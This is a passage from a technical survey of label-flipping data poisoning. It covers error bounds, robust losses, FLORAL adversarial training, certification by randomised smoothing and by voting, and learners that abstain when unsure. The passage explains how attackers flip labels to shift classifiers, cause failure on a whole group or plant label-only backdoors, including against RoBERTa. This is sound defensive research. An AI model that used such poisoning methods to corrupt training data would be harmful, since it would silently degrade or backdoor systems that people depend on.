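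In the earlier example, an attacker moves a threshold from 0.50 to 0.53 by relabelling 3% of the inputs. By the two-worlds argument, no detector that uses only the data can do better than chance here. ERM learns the threshold 0.53 and classifies 97% of inputs correctly. The attacker can only imitate rules that are close to the true one, so a learner that adopts the imitated rule is still fairly accurate.

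The same attacker could do twice as much damage by flipping slightly more than half of the labels between 0.50 and 0.56, still about 3% of the dataset. ERM would then choose 0.56 and be wrong on 6% of inputs. The bound is therefore essentially tight for ERM, as the Diochnos example in the first section also shows.

A more cautious learner could choose 0.53, which is wrong on only 3% of inputs whether the true threshold is 0.50 or 0.56. Such a compromise isn't always possible. Suppose dachshunds make up a fraction 2ρ of the photographs, the classifier must give them all the same label, and the attacker flips half of their labels. The data then look the same whether their correct label is dog or cat, so any fixed method mislabels every dachshund in one of the two cases.

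### What the bound leaves unprotected

The bound limits only the overall error, all of which can fall on one group. If a group makes up a fraction π of the data, the bound allows an error of 2ρ/π within it, or 100% if π is at most 2ρ. In CIFAR-100, where each class is 1% of the data, flipping slightly more than 0.5% of the labels could make ERM fail on an entire class while the overall error stays near 1%.

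The bound also doesn't cover backdoors, because inputs with the trigger don't occur in ordinary data and so don't count towards the error. FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack, could succeed almost every time with 2% of the labels flipped, yet it reduced ordinary accuracy by much less than the 4% that the bound would allow.

The bound is also too loose to be useful for deep networks. A small CIFAR-10 network with 270,000 weights of 32 bits each has up to 2^8,640,000 possible settings, so with 50,000 examples the sampling term exceeds 700%.

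### Why ERM may be too slow

Finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements can be very hard. Diochnos presents a proof by Angluin and Laird for rules that answer "yes" when an input has every feature on some list. The proof turns a known hard problem, *vertex cover*, into a training set. The problem is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each of the network's n points becomes a feature, and the training set contains:

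- for each point, one "yes" example that lacks only that point's feature;
- for each link, n + 1 copies of a "no" example that lacks the features of the two points it joins.

A list classifies a link's examples correctly if it includes at least one of the link's two points. Each point on the list causes one mistake, on that point's "yes" example. Missing a link causes n + 1 mistakes, more than including every point would. The list with the fewest mistakes is therefore the smallest set of points that touches every link. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, so ERM is at least as hard.

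The rules themselves can still be learned quickly under random noise, and Diochnos describes a method that does this by checking one feature at a time. ERM is also easy for some classes. For example, if the label depends only on how many features an input has, a learner can group the examples by that number and take the majority label in each group.

Practical training avoids the search by minimizing a smooth loss instead of the number of disagreements. The 2ρ bound then no longer applies, because one wrong label can add more to the loss than many right ones. With the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln p, a label to which the network gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6, about as much as 44 labels with a probability of 90%.

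### Losses that limit the effect of a wrong label

*Trimmed losses* exclude the examples that the model fits worst. The learner trains on all the data, sets aside the share with the largest losses, retrains on the rest and repeats. The defender has to choose that share, so the method needs an upper bound on ρ.

The earlier classifier separates cats from dogs by snout length, and its training data includes cats at 1, 2 and 3 cm and two dogs at 10 cm labelled "cat". These two dogs, which leave-one-out retraining missed, are furthest from the average of the examples labelled "cat", so trimming two examples removes both and brings the threshold back to 5 cm.

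With four mislabelled dogs at 10 cm, the cat average rises to 6.6. The three real cats are now the worst-fitting examples, so trimming removes them first. Trimming can also discard too much even when nobody has attacked the data. Horváth and colleagues note that keeping only the examples with the smallest losses gives the cleanest but least informative subsets.

*Noise-tolerant losses* keep every example but limit what any one of them can cost. The simplest is the mean absolute error, 1 − p. Suppose there are K classes and random flips spread evenly over the wrong ones. If p is the probability of the true class, the expected loss is

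ρ + (1 − ρK/(K − 1))(1 − p).

This works because the values of 1 − p across the K classes add up to K − 1. If ρ is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of 1 − p is positive, so the noise doesn't change which classifier has the lowest expected loss. With two classes, the formula has the same form as the one for disagreement under random noise.

Pellegrino and colleagues report that this loss performs poorly on complicated datasets. *Generalised cross-entropy*, defined as (1 − p^q)/q, is a compromise between the mean absolute error, which it equals at q = 1, and cross-entropy, which it approaches as q goes to zero. At the commonly recommended q = 0.7, no example's loss can exceed 1.43. *Blurry Loss*, defined as −p^γ ln p, goes further: when p is below e^(−1/γ), training pushes the network away from the given label.

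The defender doesn't need to know ρ to use these losses, though the best settings depend on the data. But the losses rely on wrong labels being hard for the network to fit, which isn't the case in the dachshund attack.

*Loss correction* uses the flip rates directly. With two classes and random flips at rate ρ, the learner replaces the loss ℓ(y) for a label y with

[(1 − ρ)ℓ(y) − ρℓ(other label)] / (1 − 2ρ).

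This corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true label. At ρ = 20%, the given label's loss has a weight of 1.33 and the other label's loss has a weight of −0.33. The correction can also apply to preference labels for language models, which record which of two answers an annotator preferred. But it works only if the flips are random and the defender knows their rate. An attacker's flips aren't random, and the attacker doesn't disclose their rate.

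### Training against simulated flips

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, simulate the attacker during training. Their method, FLORAL, uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary depends on only some of the training examples. Each example has a weight that measures its influence on the boundary. In every round, FLORAL does the following:

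1. Find the B examples with the largest weights.
2. Flip the labels of k of them, chosen at random.
3. Take one training step on the altered labels, then adjust the weights so that they satisfy the SVM's constraints again.

The aim is a boundary that doesn't depend heavily on a few labels. If the dataset is already poisoned, some of the simulated flips restore true labels, and Bal and colleagues report that 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels were restored this way. The defender has to choose B and k without knowing how many labels are wrong. In their experiments, Bal and colleagues set B to twice k and varied k from 1% to 25% of the training set.

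Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on Moon, a synthetic dataset of points in two curved groups, and on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. They flipped the labels of points far from the boundary in Moon and of influential reviews in IMDB. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data at the end of training. "Neighbour relabelling" means applying Paudice and colleagues' method and then training an SVM. The neural network for IMDB is RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

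| Data | Labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Neighbour relabelling | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| Moon | 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
| Moon | 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 64.7% |
| IMDB | 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| IMDB | 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 86.1% |
| IMDB | 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 77.2% |

On IMDB with 40% of labels flipped, FLORAL beats RoBERTa by 9.2 points. But a plain SVM that uses RoBERTa's representation of each review beats RoBERTa by 8.7 points, so FLORAL's simulated flips add only about half a point. They help more on Moon, where FLORAL beats the plain SVM by five points at the highest rate of flipped labels.

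On IMDB, relabelling did much worse than leaving the labels alone, even though Bal and colleagues had tuned the relabelling method to the true share of flips. Correcting for random flips didn't help either. With 25% of labels flipped on Moon, an SVM that assumes every label flips independently at the same rate scored 69.3%, below the plain SVM's 71.7%.

FLORAL has no guarantee on accuracy. Bal and colleagues prove only that training converges to an equilibrium between the model and the simulated attacker if it starts close enough to that equilibrium. They warn that the defence may work less well against other attacks.

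### Certificates from random flips

*Randomised smoothing* protects a prediction by adding noise to the training labels. The defender makes many copies of the labels, flips each label in each copy with probability q, trains a classifier on each copy and returns the most common prediction. A few flips by an attacker make little difference because each copy already contains many random flips.

Let p be the probability that a classifier trained on such a copy gives the winning answer. With two classes, r flips cannot change the answer if

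r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) < −½ ln(4p(1 − p)).

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the r flips change the distribution of the noisy labels. Training on the labels can't increase that divergence. The right side is the smallest divergence that could lower the winning answer's probability from p to one half.

| Random flip rate q | Flips certified at p = 0.90 | Flips certified at p = 0.99 |
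|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 6 | 19 |
| 45% | 25 | 80 |

Useful certificates therefore require very noisy labels. At q = 40%, ERM needs 25 times as many examples as it would with clean labels, by the 1/(1 − 2ρ)² rule for random noise. Without that much data, the classifiers become less accurate and p falls, which also weakens the certificate. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) states that the published method also works only with linear classifiers.

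### Certificates from a vote

*Partition aggregation* works with any kind of model. The defender divides the training set into k parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Flipping one label affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models classify a photograph, 700 vote for "dog", 200 for "cat" and the rest for other classes. The most a flip can do is turn a vote for "dog" into a vote for "cat", which reduces the lead of 500 by two. The answer is therefore certain to survive 250 flips, or 249 if ties go to "cat". In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the certificate covers

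⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋ flips,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

The argument also works starting from the suspect labels, which are all the defender has. Correcting 250 wrong labels would change at most 250 votes, so if the attacker flipped no more than 250 labels, training on the clean labels would give the same answer. For this to hold, an example's label must not influence which part it joins. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns each example to a part using a hash, a fixed calculation on the example's features.

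*Certified accuracy* is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any permitted set of label flips. Gosch and colleagues cite a result on CIFAR-10, with the training data split into 1,000 parts, in which certified accuracy was 50% against 392 flips, or 0.8% of the labels. With 1,000 models, no certificate can exceed 500 flips.

The certificate also covers label-only backdoors, because it holds for the exact input on which the models vote, including any trigger. But the 50% figure is for ordinary test images. Images with a trigger may split the vote more evenly, so fewer of them would be certified against 392 flips.

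Certifying robustness to more label flips requires splitting the data into more parts, which leaves each model with fewer labels. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts leaves 50 labels per model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues reduce the harm by first learning features from all the images without labels, which is safe because the attacker can't change the images.

Splitting the labels among many models reduces accuracy more when the dataset is small. Gosch and colleagues classified research papers in Cora-ML, a citation network with seven topics. A single model was 78.8% accurate, but a vote among 80 models was only about 40% accurate, because each model had about ten labels. They then had each model create more labels by spreading its few labels along the citation links, training on the result, and adding its most confident predictions. This raised the vote's accuracy to around 80%. The certificate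 still holds because each model creates its extra labels using only the labels in its own part of the data.

### Looking inside the models

The vote certificate assumes that a single flip can change any model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips it takes to change each model's vote, then find the set of models that an attacker could change with the fewest flips.

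Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and changing the vote of any of the eight takes at least 40 label flips. An attacker has to change at least three of those votes to change the answer, so the answer stays the same under any 119 flips. The ordinary certificate would guarantee it against at most three.

On CIFAR-10, the median certificate for correctly classified images covered 219 label flips with ten models, compared with 173 with 1,000 models of the same type. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. These results depend on strong *regularisation*, a penalty that stops the models from relying heavily on any one label. With weak regularisation, using more models helped.

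Counting the flips is easy for some models. With two classes coded as −1 and +1 and sufficiently strong regularisation, the type of network they study classifies a test input by the sign of

Σ yᵢQᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of training example i and Qᵢ measures its similarity to the test input. Suppose the sum is positive and the individual terms are 5, 4, 3, 1 and −2, for a total of 11. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term. The attacker's best plan is to flip the largest terms first. Flipping the 5 leaves a total of 1, and flipping the 4 as well gives −7. The prediction therefore survives any one flip but not every pair.

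Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied this method to a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 and could still certify some correct predictions against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. With the earlier vote certificates, the number of certified predictions fell to zero by 500 flips. The researchers acknowledge that such strong regularisation may not give the best accuracy on clean data, but report that the accuracy remains competitive.

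These calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's output differs from that of an infinitely wide one, though the difference shrinks as the width grows, so a certificate for a real network holds only approximately.

### Exact certificates

An exact certificate gives the maximum number of label flips that a prediction can withstand, while most methods give only a lower bound on that number. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first exact certificate for neural networks. Exact certification is difficult because the prediction depends on a model trained on the labels the attacker chooses, so checking every choice would require retraining the model for each one.

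Their method replaces the retraining with equations:

1. Training a very wide network with a certain loss gives the same predictions as training an SVM with a suitable measure of similarity between inputs.
2. A known set of conditions describes the trained SVM exactly, so these conditions can take the place of the training step.
3. Extra variables turn the conditions into a *mixed-integer linear program*, a type of optimisation problem for which standard software exists.
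4. The software searches for the permitted flips that push the prediction furthest towards the other class. If even these don't change it, the prediction is certified. If they do, the solution is a working attack.

Such programs are NP-hard, and this one has three yes-or-no variables for every training label. In practice the method handles at most a few hundred labels. Most of the tests used far fewer. A two-topic version of Cora-ML, for example, had 20. Against a single flipped label, the most robust type of network had a certified accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 22.7% for a network that ignored the citation links.

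Sabanayagam and colleagues couldn't certify any individual prediction against four label flips, because for every test paper, some set of four flips changed the prediction. But an attacker who wants general damage has to choose one set of flips for the whole test set. A *collective certificate* guarantees that a minimum number of predictions will survive whichever set the attacker chooses, and for four flips that minimum was more than 40% of the predictions. The individual certificate is the relevant one if the attacker cares about one particular paper.

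### Predictions with a guarantee of correctness

A certificate of stability doesn't show that a prediction is right. A classifier that always predicts "dog" has a perfect certificate for every input because its predictions don't depend on the training labels. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) propose learners that either guarantee a correct answer or abstain. For each input, the learner returns an answer and a number η. The answer is correct if the true rule is among the candidate rules the learner considers and the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training set.

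The method uses the same observation as the 2ρ bound. If the attacker flipped at most a fraction η of the labels, the true rule disagrees with at most that fraction of them. The learner therefore considers every candidate rule within this limit. If they all give the same answer for an input, that answer must be right. Otherwise the learner abstains.

In the threshold example, the labels switch at 0.53 and the budget is 3%. Every threshold between 0.50 and 0.56 disagrees with at most 3% of the labels. The learner doesn't have to determine whether anybody moved the threshold, because it answers with certainty outside that interval and abstains inside it, on 6% of inputs.

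The learner can find the best classifier that answers "cat" for a given photograph without listing all the candidates. It adds many copies of the photograph, labelled "cat", to the training set and runs ERM, then does the same with "dog". Suppose the best classifier that answers "dog" disagrees with 1% of the original labels, and the best that answers "cat" disagrees with 8%. The answer "dog" is then correct for any budget below 8%.

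Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give this guarantee on a meaningfully larger set of inputs. Their attacker knows the test input in advance and can replace whole examples, so the guarantee also covers label flips.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes the true rule is among the candidates. If no candidate is perfect, the learner can be wrong, but only on inputs where every candidate with low error is wrong too. Using candidates as flexible as deep networks would make the learner abstain almost everywhere, because a deep network can usually fit either label for any one photograph without changing its other answers much. Each prediction also requires several runs of ERM, which can be slow. For linear classifiers, Balcan and colleagues give a fast algorithm that works when the inputs follow certain smooth, single-peaked distributions.

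### Combining the approaches

Suspicion scores can guide training instead of deletion. Horváth and colleagues briefly trained three models, then trained a network more often on examples whose difficulty the models disagreed about and less often on consistently hard ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with wrong labels, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.6 points over ordinary training, and the network memorised 83% to 87% fewer of the wrong labels. On clean data, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. DivideMix, which separates suspect labels and corrects them during training, gave similar accuracy but took 4.8 times as long.

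Robust training can also improve detection, as Pellegrino and colleagues found when they used noise-tolerant losses to train the models that confident learning and area under the margin rely on. They tested random flips and human mistakes, but not labels chosen by an attacker.

Deleting suspect labels before dividing the data weakens the certificate, because one flip can change the suspicion scores of many other examples and so affect many models. The vote then no longer proves that the prediction is the same as it would have been without an attack. It still proves that, if few enough of the remaining labels are wrong, correcting them would not change the prediction.

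Suppose a dataset has 1,500 flips among 50,000 labels and the defender deletes the 5,000 most suspicious examples. If the detector's AUROC is 0.99, the earlier bound implies that at most 197 flips survive, and a vote of 700 to 200 covers them. At an AUROC of 0.96, as many as 694 flips could survive, but a vote among 1,000 models can cover at most 500.

| | Detection | Robust training | Certification |
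|---|---|---|---|
| Need for ρ | Not for ranking labels, but usually for deciding how many to delete | A budget for trimming and FLORAL, exact flip rates for loss correction, neither for ERM or noise-tolerant losses | Not for computing the number of flips covered, but for judging whether it is high enough |
| Need for trusted data | Often, to set cut-offs or measure error rates | Not for training, but useful for tuning | None |
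| What is guaranteed | Little without assumptions about the inputs, the true rule or the attack | For ERM, an overall error of about 2ρ if the true rule is a candidate; for most methods used with networks, nothing | That a prediction survives a stated number of flips; for robustly reliable learners, that it is correct if the true rule is a candidate |
| Computing cost | From scoring with an existing network to several training runs | From one ordinary training run to several; exact ERM can be NP-hard | Often hundreds of small models; exact certificates are limited to small datasets or special models |
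| Typical failure | Misses flips that look normal and deletes correct labels in rare groups | Good overall accuracy hides failure on a small group or on inputs with a trigger | Covers too few flips, loses accuracy or abstains too often |
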